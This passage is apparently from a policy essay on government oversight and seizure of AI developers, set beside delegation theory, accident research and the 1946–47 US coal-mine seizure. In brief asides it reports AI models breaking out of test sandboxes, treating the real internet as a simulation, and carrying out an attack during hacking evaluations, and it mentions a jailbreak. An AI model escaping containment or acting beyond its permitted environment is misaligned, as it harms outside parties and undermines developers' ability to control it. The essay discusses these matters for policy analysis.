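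CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff answered its questions in Washington, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. This was much less disruptive than the Fable order because the testing came first and no customer lost a tool it already depended on. However, the White House had also taken over choosing the users, which developers normally do themselves. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default.

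The administration reportedly finished the framework required by Executive Order 14409 in early August, but kept it secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, since governments have long done the same with other technologies that have military uses. She objects that a developer can't find out what makes its model subject to review, how long a review can last or how to challenge the result. Older export rules gave companies public thresholds, such as the strength of an encryption key, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. De Mooy thinks officials could do something similar for AI.

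In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over military use, made the threat behind the voluntary framework explicit. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he promised to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that didn't cooperate with the government. The Cato Institute objected that no rule defines when a company has failed to cooperate. It feared that a president could use such a vague standard to punish a developer whose models he considered politically biased.

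### Licensing without a licensing law

Critics argue that this amounts to a licensing system. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the case most fully. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. Participation is formally voluntary, but OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after officials had shown what they could do to Anthropic. Conner's think tank is progressive, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

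Conner is right that the system works as licensing in practice, because a company can't safely refuse to apply. It also has no published rules. He imagines a White House that gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Nobody has reported this happening, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

The administration's defenders can reply that someone has to be able to stop a release quickly. Congress hasn't created a proper procedure, and a public rulemaking could take months while a dangerous model stayed online. Conner thinks the executive branch may need a power to restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments if it follows a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner and Anthropic mostly disagree with the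 administration about what officials should have to show and to whom.

The Atlantic Council published a more specific proposal. CAISI would assess the model, and the Commerce Department could restrict it only based on a written CAISI finding. To suspend a widely used model in an emergency, officials would need to find broad, ongoing harm and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

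The 30-day limit wouldn't have shortened the Fable shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The written finding would have made more difference, because the testers would have had to examine the jailbreak before the order instead of after it. But "ongoing harm" is too strict a test for some dangers. If a model were about to give out a working design for a biological weapon, officials should be able to act before anyone used it. A test based on imminent harm, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would allow that and still require evidence.

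The Fable case may have made companies more reluctant to disclose jailbreaks, especially in their own models. Amazon's researchers reported one, as security researchers are supposed to do, and within days their report had helped to shut down the product. Some Amazon employees were soon joking that their company had "snitched". The Atlantic Council therefore also recommends that the thresholds for a government review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer.

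## What theory predicts when a distant authority decides

The officials who restricted Fable knew less about its safeguards than Anthropic did, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the problem small. Economists have long studied whether a distant authority should trust better-informed people who want something slightly different or decide without them. Sociologists who study accidents have asked a similar question about control rooms and flight decks.

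### Local knowledge and uniform rules

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that central economic planners could never gather the knowledge they needed. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. Planners work from statistics, which have to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. A government register might list two coding agents as "connected to the internet", although one can only download software libraries and the other runs on a machine that holds the payroll passwords.

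Hayek also thought that planning gets harder as circumstances change faster. That counts against distant control of AI models, since Fable's June conditions were out of date by November.

But Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be the best holder of scientific knowledge. Whether a model tends to deceive its users is scientific knowledge, because the tendency is in the weights and is therefore present wherever the model is deployed. A central laboratory that tested every company's models could know more about it than any customer, and perhaps more than any one developer. Hayek also conceded that the "man on the spot" needs information from outside his own surroundings. In Hayek's account, prices supply it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to know why. No price reflects how much damage a developer's agents might do to a stranger's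 servers, so the developer would have to learn this some other way, such as through incident reports or legal liability.

The economist Wallace Oates gave a more exact argument for local decisions about public services in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If a service costs the same whoever provides it and affects nobody outside the area, local governments that choose the right amount for their own residents do at least as well as a central government that gives every area the same amount.

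The same reasoning applies to safety conditions on a scale from 0, the tightest, to 1, the loosest. Suppose the right condition is 0.2 for one deployment and 0.8 for another. A uniform rule of 0.5 is wrong by 0.3 in both cases. If the loss from an error is its square, the uniform rule produces a loss of 0.09 per deployment, while correct local choices produce none. Now suppose the harm falls mostly on outsiders, and local people who ignore it choose conditions that are 0.4 too loose. The loss from local choice is then 0.16 per deployment, so the uniform rule is better. The two arrangements do equally well when ignoring harm to outsiders makes local conditions 0.3 too loose.

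The obvious objection to Oates is that a central authority doesn't have to treat both deployments the same. It could set 0.2 for one and 0.8 for the other. But to do that it needs the local details, and the people who have them may not report them honestly.

### A biased expert and an ignorant centre

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a biased expert can credibly tell a decision-maker. Wolitzky (2024) sets out the simple case that economists usually teach in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course. The right condition is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the local side knows where. The loss is again the square of the error. The local side wants a condition looser than the right one by a fixed amount, b, its bias.

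If the centre delegates, the local side always chooses a condition that is too loose by its bias, b, and the loss is b². With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.01.

The centre could instead keep the decision and ask for advice. It can't take the advice literally, because a local side that expected to be believed would always report a number 0.1 too high. With b = 0.1, a single message can credibly convey only whether the right condition lies below or above 0.3. The centre then picks the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the right condition is exactly 0.3, the local side would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is 0.3³/12 + 0.7³/12, or about 0.031. This is about three times the loss under delegation, because the centre loses more from vague advice than it would from the local side's bias.

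A centre with no information about the case at hand picks 0.5 every time, and its average loss is 1/12 (about 0.083). *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the same model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, gives the same figure.

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that delegation is better in a fairly wide range of cases. A centre should hand over the decision as long as the conflict of interest, or bias, isn't too large compared with the centre's own uncertainty. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Koessler, 2008), a set of lecture slides, puts the limit at a bias of about 0.289 in the simple case. Honest advice in a single message becomes impossible above 0.25. Between those two values, the centre should let the local side decide even though it can't believe anything the local side reports.

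With a bias of 0.35, delegation loses 0.1225, while a blind centre loses only 0.083. But that comparison assumes that the centre wants the right condition. If political pressure pushes it 0.2 too far in either direction, its bias adds 0.2², or 0.04, and its total loss rises to about 0.123, about the same as under delegation.

| Who decides | Loss when local bias is 0.1 | Loss when local bias is 0.35 |
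|---|---|---|
| Local side, freely | 0.010 | 0.1225 |
| Centre, after one message from the local side | 0.031 | 0.083 (the message conveys nothing) |
| Centre, blind | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Centre, blind and biased by 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.123 |
| Centre, advised through a neutral go-between | 0.030 | 0.076 |
| Local side, under the best central limit | 0.009 | 0.065 |

The direction of the political pressure matters once the centre has time to listen to the developer. Suppose officials lean towards looser conditions by 0.2 and the developer does so by 0.35. They disagree by only 0.15, so the developer can credibly give them some information, and the loss falls to 0.083. If officials instead lean towards tighter conditions by 0.2, the disagreement is 0.55 and they learn nothing from the developer.

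The last two rows of the table come from *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009). The go-between hears the local side and passes on a deliberately imprecise recommendation, so the local side gains less by exaggerating.

The best binding rule is for the centre to set a limit at 1 − b, where b is the local side's bias, and let the local side choose anything tighter. With a bias of 0.1, the limit is 0.9 and changes the outcome only in the loosest fifth of cases. With a bias of 0.35, the limit drops to 0.65 and binds in 70% of cases, but the local side still uses its knowledge in the rest. At both levels of bias, this rule does better than either free delegation or a centre that decides without local knowledge. If the local side were too cautious instead, as a developer worried about its reputation might be, the best rule would set a minimum amount of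 use that it has to allow.

A limit like this works only if the centre can commit to not overriding choices made within it, which is hard for a government with emergency powers. Dessein found that a centre that delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one that gives up control completely, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. People who expect a veto propose what they think will get through. When Lutnick lifted the controls on Fable, he kept the right to reimpose them, which gives Anthropic a reason to consider what will alarm officials as well as what is safe.

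### Haste, evidence and spillovers

An emergency leaves less time for advice. With a bias of 0.1, the centre's loss rises from 0.031 to 0.083 if it receives no message instead of one. Extending the conversation beyond one message helps much less. According to Goltsman and colleagues, two rounds of talk do as well as an ideal mediator when the bias is at most 1/8, but at 0.1 that lowers the loss only from 0.031 to 0.030. In this model, a short call to the people who know the system is nearly as useful as a long negotiation, provided that each side expects the other to listen.

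*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that advice can always collapse: the adviser learns nothing and recommends at random, the centre ignores the recommendation, and neither can fix this alone. Delegation doesn't carry the same risk because it doesn't depend on anyone believing a recommendation. The Friday calls between Anthropic and the White House may have come close to such a collapse.

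*Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that a centre that deals repeatedly with the same adviser can do better than if it learned nothing, however biased the adviser is. The result requires that each side can see, after every round, essentially how the other was behaving. A government and a developer that expect to work together for years might achieve something similar, but a developer that expects officials to seize it next week has little reason to protect its reputation with them.

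Evidence that the centre can check makes a much bigger difference than talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate family of economic models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Suppose a developer can hand over its test results or withhold them. Officials assume the worst of any developer that withholds them, so one with good results hands them over. A developer with middling results then does the same, to avoid looking like one with bad results, and eventually only those with the very worst results withhold them. Koessler notes that the centre's loss falls to zero in the simple case.

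An official who can inspect logs and rerun tests may not need the power to direct the company. This is a strong argument for the weakest form of government control. But verification takes time, and in the Fable case the comparison with weaker models came only after the order.

Advice can also work better than delegation because having to persuade someone can change what an expert investigates. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses which facts to investigate. An expert who will make the decision investigates what matters to him, while one who has to persuade the centre may investigate what matters to both. When that happens, the centre does better by keeping the decision. A developer free to launch when it likes might concentrate on testing whether customers will be happy. If it had to convince an agency worried about break-ins, it would have more reason to test its sandboxes.

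The kind of official who hears the advice also matters. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one with the opposite bias. For some levels of disagreement, this arrangement works better than delegation because the senior official's filtering makes it easier for the junior one to be truthful. A cautious safety office between an eager developer and a minister might work the same way.

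Spillovers enter the model through the bias, b. If commercial pressure makes a safety team 0.1 too loose, and the deployment is an internal tool that can damage only the company's own files, the team's whole bias is 0.1 and it should decide. If the same team runs hacking tests that could reach other companies' computers, and it ignores 0.25 worth of harm to outsiders, its bias rises to 0.35. The team is as honest and competent as before, but even an uninformed centre would now do better, as long as it was unbiased.

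### Irreversible harm

The simple model treats a condition that is too loose as no worse than one that is too tight by the same amount. This may be roughly right for a chatbot that drafts letters, but it is badly wrong when a loose condition can cause permanent harm, such as by letting a weapon design leak.

Now suppose an error on the loose side does k times as much harm as an equal error on the tight side. Local staff who are always 0.1 too loose then have a loss of 0.01k. A blind centre should tighten its choice from 0.5 to 1/(1 + √k), which gives it a loss of k/(3(1 + √k)²). The blind centre does better than local staff when k is above about 23. At k = 100, the staff's loss is 1, while the centre's is 0.28, but the centre picks about 0.09 and so forbids nearly everything.

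When the centre is ignorant and the harm could be permanent, this supports overriding local staff to tighten a condition, but almost never to loosen one. A blind centre that stayed at 0.5 when k = 100 would lose about 4.2, four times as much as the staff it overruled. The calculation also probably overstates the local staff's bias when the stakes are high, because it holds that bias fixed at 0.1. People who understood that they might cause a catastrophe would probably be more careful, although competitors could still push them to be less so.

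An average loss also means little when one mistake could end the series of decisions being averaged. A developer that sets slightly too loose conditions on a coding assistant can adjust after users complain, but it may not get a second attempt if a model escapes its control.

The model also assumes that the local side has perfect knowledge, but real staff can be useful with far less. With a bias of 0.1, they do better than an uninformed centre if their knowledge removes more than about 12% of the uncertainty, measured as variance. But they have to be aware of how little they know, because a confident mistake can be worse than an uninformed guess. The people who ran the Hugging Face test and Anthropic's hacking tests made this kind of mistake when they believed that their environments were sealed.

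### Complex systems and tightly coupled ones

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and concluded in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He sorted systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few substitutes. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department rarely stops the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

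Complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of authority. Operators of a complex system need discretion, because no manual covers the combination of faults they face and they may have to explore before they understand it. Operators of a tightly coupled system have no time to explore, so everyone has to carry out a prepared response at once, which requires central command and strict obedience. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow thought no way of organising them could meet both demands. He wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

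*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, disputed the dilemma. Their group at Berkeley had spent years studying hazardous organisations with very few accidents, including air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers. These organisations changed who made decisions according to the situation. In quiet periods they followed rank and written procedure. When the pace rose, senior officers deferred to juniors who understood the problem better, and the usual hierarchy resumed once the pace slowed.

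La Porte and Consolini described expertise taking over in demanding work that no script quite fitted, whereas in recognised emergencies everyone followed roles they had rehearsed many times. People often summarise this as "experts take over in a crisis", which leaves out the rehearsed roles. An organisation needs both rehearsed scripts and a habit of deferring to skill, and it has to develop them beforehand.

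An earlier article from the same group, by Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Karlene Roberts (1987), describes an unusually wide stop authority, the recognised power to halt an operation. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck could suspend flight operations, and had a duty to do so on seeing a danger. The Navy didn't punish sailors who turned out to be wrong. Perrow's dilemma is less severe for stopping than for other decisions, because a halt is fast and needs no agreement about what has gone wrong. This holds only where stopping is safe. A pilot can't stop in mid-air, and a hospital that relies on a model may be unable to stop using it safely.

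Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On paper, the nuclear forces had what high-reliability researchers recommended, including strong leadership, constant training and layers of backup, but Sagan still found a long series of near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into the order to take off. Pilots in nuclear-armed interceptors headed for the runway, believing that war had begun, before an officer in a car stopped them.

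A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba. Someone was running a test tape that simulated an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon. Anthropic's models made the reverse mistake when they took the real internet for a simulation.

Sagan's explanation was partly technical, since each extra alarm adds new ways for a system to fail, and partly political. Units hid mistakes to protect careers and reputations, and commanders gave reassuring accounts of what had happened, so the organisation learned less than it should have. Secrecy and strong loyalty, which help a military unit act quickly, also made it harder for outsiders to discover its errors.

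Sagan's opponents could point out that no American weapon ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, though the military handled thousands of them for decades. Sagan thought luck had played too large a part in that record. Both sides had a selection problem, because the Berkeley group chose organisations with good records and Sagan looked for failures. His evidence seems more relevant to a government takeover of an AI developer, which would probably be both urgent and secret. The carrier crews the Berkeley group studied repeated the same landings thousands of times, in front of colleagues who could see every error.

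### Who the safety staff answer to

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who has studied many industrial disasters, makes a case for central control that doesn't depend on headquarters knowing more. In *Organising for Safety* (2019) he argues that the safety specialists at a hazardous site shouldn't answer to the site's manager, whose bonus or career depends on meeting production targets. A specialist who reports to that manager will find it hard to insist on an expensive shutdown. Hopkins would have the specialists answer to senior specialists at headquarters, in a reporting line that ends with an executive close to the chief executive.

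This keeps the expert at the site and changes only who can promote or dismiss him. In the delegation model, it leaves local knowledge unchanged and reduces b.

Headquarters can be a source of pressure too. Executives in London had demanded deep cost cuts at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Besides distance, Hopkins's proposal therefore requires safety specialists to report through a separate line from the managers responsible for output, all the way to the top, and someone there to be willing to hear bad news from them.

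### How far a frontier developer fits

Economists and accident researchers would agree that local staff should decide about a deployment when the important facts are local, any harm stays inside the organization, and people can correct mistakes. Most uses of a coding assistant inside a company meet these conditions. A central authority that set the details would lose the local knowledge Hayek described and gain little, because the company already suffers from its own bad choices.

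They would also largely agree that when a mistake in a deployment could permanently harm outsiders, the centre should set an outer limit in advance, local staff should be free to be stricter, and anyone who sees a danger should be able to stop the work. Goltsman and colleagues derive the limit mathematically, and carrier crews developed the authority to stop work through practice. Perrow would add that nobody should run a system that even these measures can't make safe enough.

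A frontier developer only partly meets the knowledge condition. It knows its models and safeguards better than any government does, but it is itself a distant authority to customers such as banks and military units, because it often knows little about how they use its models.

The developer's interests are closer to the public's on faults that annoy customers than on harm to strangers. No one has measured b for any AI company, so the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.289 can't settle a real case. They do show that the argument for central control depends on the developer's bias being large compared with both the government's ignorance and the government's own bias.

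Perrow's two properties vary between deployments of the same model. Fable's public service is loosely coupled, because a weaker model can answer the requests that its classifiers block. A large test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack is complex, because thousands of agents can affect one another in unplanned ways. It is also tightly coupled, because agents can act faster than people can stop them. Anthropic loosened the coupling when it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. That seems a better answer to Perrow's dilemma than choosing between a local and a central commander, because it gives whoever is in charge more time.

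The high-reliability findings are the hardest for a developer to claim apply to it. Its staff deal with jailbreaks every day and can learn from them, but the models change every few months, and nobody can practise losing control of one the way a crew practises landings. Officials who arrived in the middle of a crisis would be even worse placed, because they would need to know who had the most relevant skill before they could defer to that person.

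Hopkins's proposal also fits awkwardly. At an oil company, headquarters can be some distance from the pressure at one refinery. At a frontier developer, the executives who hear from the safety staff are also racing to release the next model, so an independent reporting line would have to end outside the company, perhaps with a regulator. A government that owned the developer could provide that line, but only through an agency that wasn't waiting for the model. If the defence ministry ran the company and needed its next system for a war, the minister would face the same kind of pressure as Hopkins's site manager.

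## Wartime and emergency takeovers of private companies

A war minister who owned an AI developer would want its next model on time. The US government was in a similar position when it took over railways, coal mines and a mail-order retailer to keep them running through a war or a strike. It usually took legal possession without buying the companies, and left many of their managers in place. If takeovers generally work this way, they may change little about daily work at the company while giving the government its own reasons to avoid a stoppage. The railways fit this pattern only partly, but the coal mines seized in 1946 fit it closely. At one of those mines, 111 miners died after an explosion while the government was the legal operator.

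| Takeover | Trigger | Legal basis | Who ran operations | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, December 1917 to March 1920 | Wartime congestion | A 1916 law on wartime transport | Federal managers, many of them former railway executives | Congress returned the railways under a 1920 law |
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | The company defied orders about its union contract | A 1943 law on labour disputes in war industries, though lawyers disputed whether it covered a retailer | Federal officials, mostly through existing managers | The Army withdrew in October 1945, after the war |
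| Soft-coal mines, May 1946 to June 1947 | A national strike | The same 1943 law | The owners' managers, under the Interior Department | The law expired |

### The railways in the First World War

President Woodrow Wilson put the railways under William McAdoo, his Treasury secretary. McAdoo counted 2,905 companies with about 1.7 million employees in his *Report to the President* (1918). He kept his Washington staff small and divided the country into seven regions, each run by an experienced railway executive with wide discretion.

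However, McAdoo made these directors and the managers below them give up their posts in the railway companies, because "no man can serve two masters". Company presidents who stayed with their corporations no longer had a say in running the trains. In the delegation model's terms, he kept the local knowledge and tried to reduce the bias. Managers also had less reason to fear that a rival would take their traffic while they stopped for repairs, though the war gave them a new reason to hurry.

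The Railroad Administration also created a Safety Section, whose manager wrote the paper *What Railroad Administration expects of different safety organizations* (Belnap, 1918). Railway deaths fell about 8%, from 10,087 in 1917 to 9,286 in 1918, according to official figures in *Safety on Rails*, a newspaper article from the Second World War. The total combines passengers, workers and trespassers, so it can't show whether the Safety Section made railway work safer.

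On 9 July 1918 two passenger trains collided head-on near Nashville, Tennessee, killing 101 people. The crew of a departing local train was supposed to let an incoming express pass before entering a stretch of single track, but wrongly believed it had already passed. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, blamed the crew. It also thought steel cars would have saved many of the people who died in wooden ones.

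Nobody in Washington could have known that morning which train the crew had seen. But a central authority could have paid for better signals and replaced the wooden cars, decisions that depend much less on being near the track. After six months of federal control, the managers had a new employer but still had much of the old equipment. The collision is therefore weak evidence against federal control, though it shows how little a change of command can quickly do about physical hazards.

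### Seizures in the Second World War

The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president take over plants and mines when a labour dispute threatened war production. The coal seizure orders became fairly standard. *Executive Order 9474* (Roosevelt, 1944) and *Executive Order 9548* (Truman, 1945) both directed the Interior secretary to let managers keep their functions as far as possible. Both orders, like *Executive Order 9393* (Roosevelt, 1943), also required him to return a mine within 60 days of its output recovering.

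The government therefore had to return a mine to its owner once the mine produced as much coal as before, even if it was still dangerous. In practice the government could stay much longer than 60 days, and Coal Age (2012) reports that the 1943–44 seizures lasted roughly 13 months.

The Montgomery Ward case shows that even a dramatic seizure could change little. The company refused to extend its union contract as the War Labor Board had ordered, and in April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. The first seizure lasted about two weeks. In December the Army took over the company's properties in seven cities, but it relied mostly on people who already knew how to run them. Avery kept control of the rest of the business. A judge soon ruled that the 1943 law didn't cover a retailer, but the Army stayed while the government appealed.

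The dispute was about labour terms, so it provides almost no evidence about accidents. But it does show that a government can seize a company to change one term and leave most other decisions as they were. Officials who seized an AI developer because it refused one military use might likewise leave its other safety conditions alone until one of them prevented something else they wanted to do.

### A safety code for the seized coal mines

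In the spring of 1946 the coal owners and the United Mine Workers failed to agree on a new contract, and the miners went on strike. President Truman's seizure order of 21 May, *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession*, called coal indispensable to the economy. It put the mines under Julius Krug, the Interior secretary, and again directed that managers keep their functions as far as possible. Each mine's manager became the "operating manager for the United States", much as the steel companies' presidents would in 1952.

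Wieck's *The Miners' Case and the Public Interest* (1947) collected the main documents of the dispute. In the introduction, Mary van Kleeck described the federal administrator as "a kind of chief personnel manager" for the industry, whose owners still controlled policy.

Yet the seizure produced a binding federal safety code for coal mines, which Congress had never passed. The Bureau of Mines had been able to enter mines without the owner's consent since 1941, but it couldn't enforce its inspectors' recommendations. On 29 May Krug agreed with John L. Lewis, the union's president, that the government would impose a code in the mines it held. The owners protested the next day and kept objecting throughout the eight weeks it took to write the code, which came into force on 29 July.

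The agreement and the code provided two ways to get miners out of danger quickly. A union safety committee at each mine could require the manager to remove everyone from an area the committee believed was immediately dangerous. A federal inspector who found "imminent and serious danger" had to warn the manager and telephone the Bureau's director, but couldn't order the miners out himself. The director would tell the Coal Mines Administrator, who ran the seized mines for Krug, and the administrator had to get the miners out.

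Reports of less urgent violations went up the same chain more slowly. If the manager didn't fix the problem promptly, the Bureau's director investigated and reported it to the administrator, who could hold hearings and discipline or replace the manager.

The administrator could also loosen these rules. He could take away a safety committee's power if he thought its members were misusing it, and could suspend parts of the code to prevent "irreparable damage or great injustice". Vice-Admiral Ben Moreell, the first administrator, wrote that the rules had to allow for maximum production "consistent with reasonable safety conditions". On paper, the rules made safety conditions much stricter, but they depended on an official who was also responsible for maintaining coal production.

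Federal inspectors made 1,723 inspections between July and the following March. Lewis, using figures from the Bureau's director, said they found 46,521 violations, an average of 27 per inspection. Only two mines complied with the whole code.

### Where the Centralia warnings went

The Centralia No. 5 mine in southern Illinois was dry and full of coal dust. Near the end of each shift, miners set off explosives to loosen coal. At 3:26 p.m. on 25 March 1947, one of these charges ignited dust in the air while 142 men were underground. Burns and the force of the blast killed 65 of them, and the poisonous gas left by the explosion killed another 46.

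Miners already knew that covering coal dust with rock dust, which doesn't burn, could stop such an explosion from spreading. US Deadly Events' *1947 — Mar 25, blasting causes dust explosion, Centralia No. 5* quotes the Bureau of Mines' final report, which found rock dust on parts of the haulage roads but none in the rooms where miners dug coal, or within 500 feet of the working faces of the tunnels. According to the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion*, the explosion stopped when it reached the rock-dusted zones. The dust and the blasting methods broke both Illinois law and the federal code.

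The inspectors already knew all of this. The journalist John Bartlow Martin traced their warnings through the files for his Harper's Magazine article, *The blast in Centralia no. 5* (1948). *The Reporter and the Mine Disaster* (Boomhower, 2018) describes what Martin found.

Driscoll Scanlan, the state inspector, had repeatedly reported the dust. Robert Medill, the director of the state mining department, hadn't seen Scanlan's first 13 reports, which went to his deputy, who read only some of them. The department sent the company's Chicago office form letters agreeing with Scanlan, but the company neither replied nor followed his recommendations. Federal inspectors found the same violations from 1942 onwards, and the company ignored their findings too.

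About a year before the explosion, four officials of the miners' local union, three of whom later died in the mine, wrote to Governor Dwight Green of Illinois. They praised Scanlan, blamed his superiors and asked Green to make the department enforce the law, "to please save our lives". According to an Associated Press report in the Mine Rescue Association's collection, an investigating committee told Green that the complaint "sounds a good deal worse than it really is".

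The federal seizure gave inspectors' findings more legal force but didn't change what happened in the mine. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2015) reports two federal inspections in the six months before the explosion, the second five days before it. Both found serious violations. A company officer later said the company had been working on the recommendations but couldn't finish them all in a few days. That might have excused a delay after the last inspection, but it hardly excused a delay that had lasted since 1942.

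Several people could have stopped the work. The manager could have kept the miners out until he had dealt with the dust, and Illinois officials could have enforced the state mining law. The Coal Mines Administrator could have replaced the manager or closed the mine. Lewis accused Krug, who was responsible for the whole federal operation, of "criminal negligence".

The code's emergency procedure applied only to "imminent and serious danger", which made it a poor fit for this mine. Centralia had been dusty for years without exploding, so an inspector might hesitate to call disaster imminent on any particular day, even though a constant danger could still kill people. The code's slower procedure was meant for such violations, but no one used it to make the company fix the mine.

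The miners' own power to stop work is harder to assess. The safety committee could order men out of an "unsafe area", but at Centralia the dust was a problem in much of the mine. An order to leave could have cost everyone their wages, and the administrator could have treated it as misuse of the committee's power. A sailor who stopped flights on the aircraft carriers the Berkeley researchers studied didn't have to worry about his shipmates' pay. The risks of ordering miners out may help explain why men who feared an explosion kept going to work, though they don't prove why the committee didn't act.

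The government also had reasons to avoid interrupting production. In the autumn of 1946, Lewis had tried to end the agreement with Krug and get better pay. The government obtained a court order against him, and miners stayed out for about two and a half weeks before he sent them back. The Department of Justice (1947) argued in the Supreme Court that a 60-day coal stoppage would put five million people out of work and cost the government $280 million in taxes every 30 days.

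Lewis told Congress after the explosion that the strike had at least kept men out of unsafe mines, and that he had hoped to negotiate better safety terms (testimony excerpted in Past Daily's *April 3, 1947*). His union's published demands that October mostly concerned pay, hours and welfare, so the strike was probably not mainly about safety. Still, the court order that protected the coal supply also took away the miners' most powerful means of stopping work.

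Krug was in charge of both the seized mines and the department that inspected them. As Solid Fuels Administrator, he was also responsible for the country's coal supply. The inspectors therefore had no separate official to go to who could close a mine without worrying about fuel. Hopkins warned against the same arrangement, with a site manager in the role the government had here.

### The closure of 518 mines

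On 3 April, nine days after the explosion, Krug closed 518 mines employing 102,000 people. These mines were about a fifth of those under federal control, and his officials chose them mainly for explosion hazards such as poor ventilation, missing rock dust and unsafe blasting.

Krug didn't need a new law or new inspections to close the mines. Federal inspectors had already reported the hazards. Hayek's problem of getting local knowledge to the centre was therefore only part of what went wrong. Krug's department had enough information and authority to act before Centralia, but acted only when the deaths had made delay politically damaging. The closures also caused unusually little disruption that week, because the miners were already out on a six-day memorial stoppage for the dead.

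According to Wieck, a closed mine could reopen if its union safety committee joined the manager in certifying that it was safe. Otherwise, a federal inspector had to reinspect it and the administrator had to approve the reopening. The other 2,013 mines could resume work once their managers had reviewed the latest inspection reports, consulted the committees and certified that there was no imminent danger. Krug also asked the governors of 15 states to correct dangerous conditions in 162 mines that the government didn't hold.

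Lewis demanded that every mine violating the code stay closed, which would have shut almost the entire industry. Many safety committees didn't want to decide whether a mine was safe from explosions, a difficult technical question. Some people in Washington accused the union of deliberately prolonging the shutdown. The committees' objection was reasonable, because the government had asked them to share responsibility for a judgement that its own inspectors were better trained to make.

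Several state mining departments disputed the federal findings. A spokesman for the Illinois coal owners blamed the six-day working week, which he said left too little time for safety maintenance. He had an interest in excusing the owners, but the explanation is plausible. If he was right, the government could have improved safety without better inspections by accepting less coal in return for regular maintenance time.

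The government reported that coal production was about normal from 14 April, a week after the memorial stoppage ended. The mines may have fixed their worst hazards quickly, or managers and committees may have approved some mines too easily. Other mines could also have made up for the ones that stayed closed. Production figures alone can't show how much safer the mines had become.

Federal control ended on 30 June, according to Coal Age's history of the industry, and the code became voluntary in the returned mines. Congress asked owners and states to follow it that summer, but most states outside the Northeast ignored the request, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety Code of 1946-47*. *1947* (2015), a history page from the federal mine safety agency (MSHA), adds that the new law had no enforcement provisions and that its standards expired after a year. On 24 July an explosion killed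 27 people at another Illinois mine, described in *1947 — July 24, Old Ben No. 8 Coal Mine* (Blanchard, 2023). Congress did not give the Bureau of Mines power to order miners out of imminent danger until 1952, according to MSHA's *1952* (2015).

Federal control may still have made coal mining safer on average. McKinney (1947), a socialist columnist, scornfully quotes a claim that the death rate had fallen below that of the previous six years. Even if the claim is correct, the fall could have had other causes, such as changes in how miners worked. Centralia was dangerous before the seizure, so federal control didn't create the hazard. The clearest criticism is that the government gained unusually strong powers to make the mines safe but barely used them until after the explosion.

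### Differences between a coal mine and an AI developer

The coal seizure is most relevant to a government that takes over an AI developer to keep using its model. If officials acted because a model was escaping its developer's control, they would first try to stop the model. At least at first, they would have less reason to tolerate known hazards for the sake of output. That could change if the armed forces or hospitals came to depend on the model, as American industry depended on coal.

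Coal mining was a known technology, so inspectors could explain how the dust would explode and tell the company what to do about it. An AI developer, by contrast, may know that a model sometimes breaks out of test environments without knowing how to train that tendency away. Officials in charge could ignore a fixable problem, as Krug did, but they could also face problems that even a careful government couldn't fix. A chain of telephone calls would also be far too slow when thousands of AI agents can attack a computer network within minutes.

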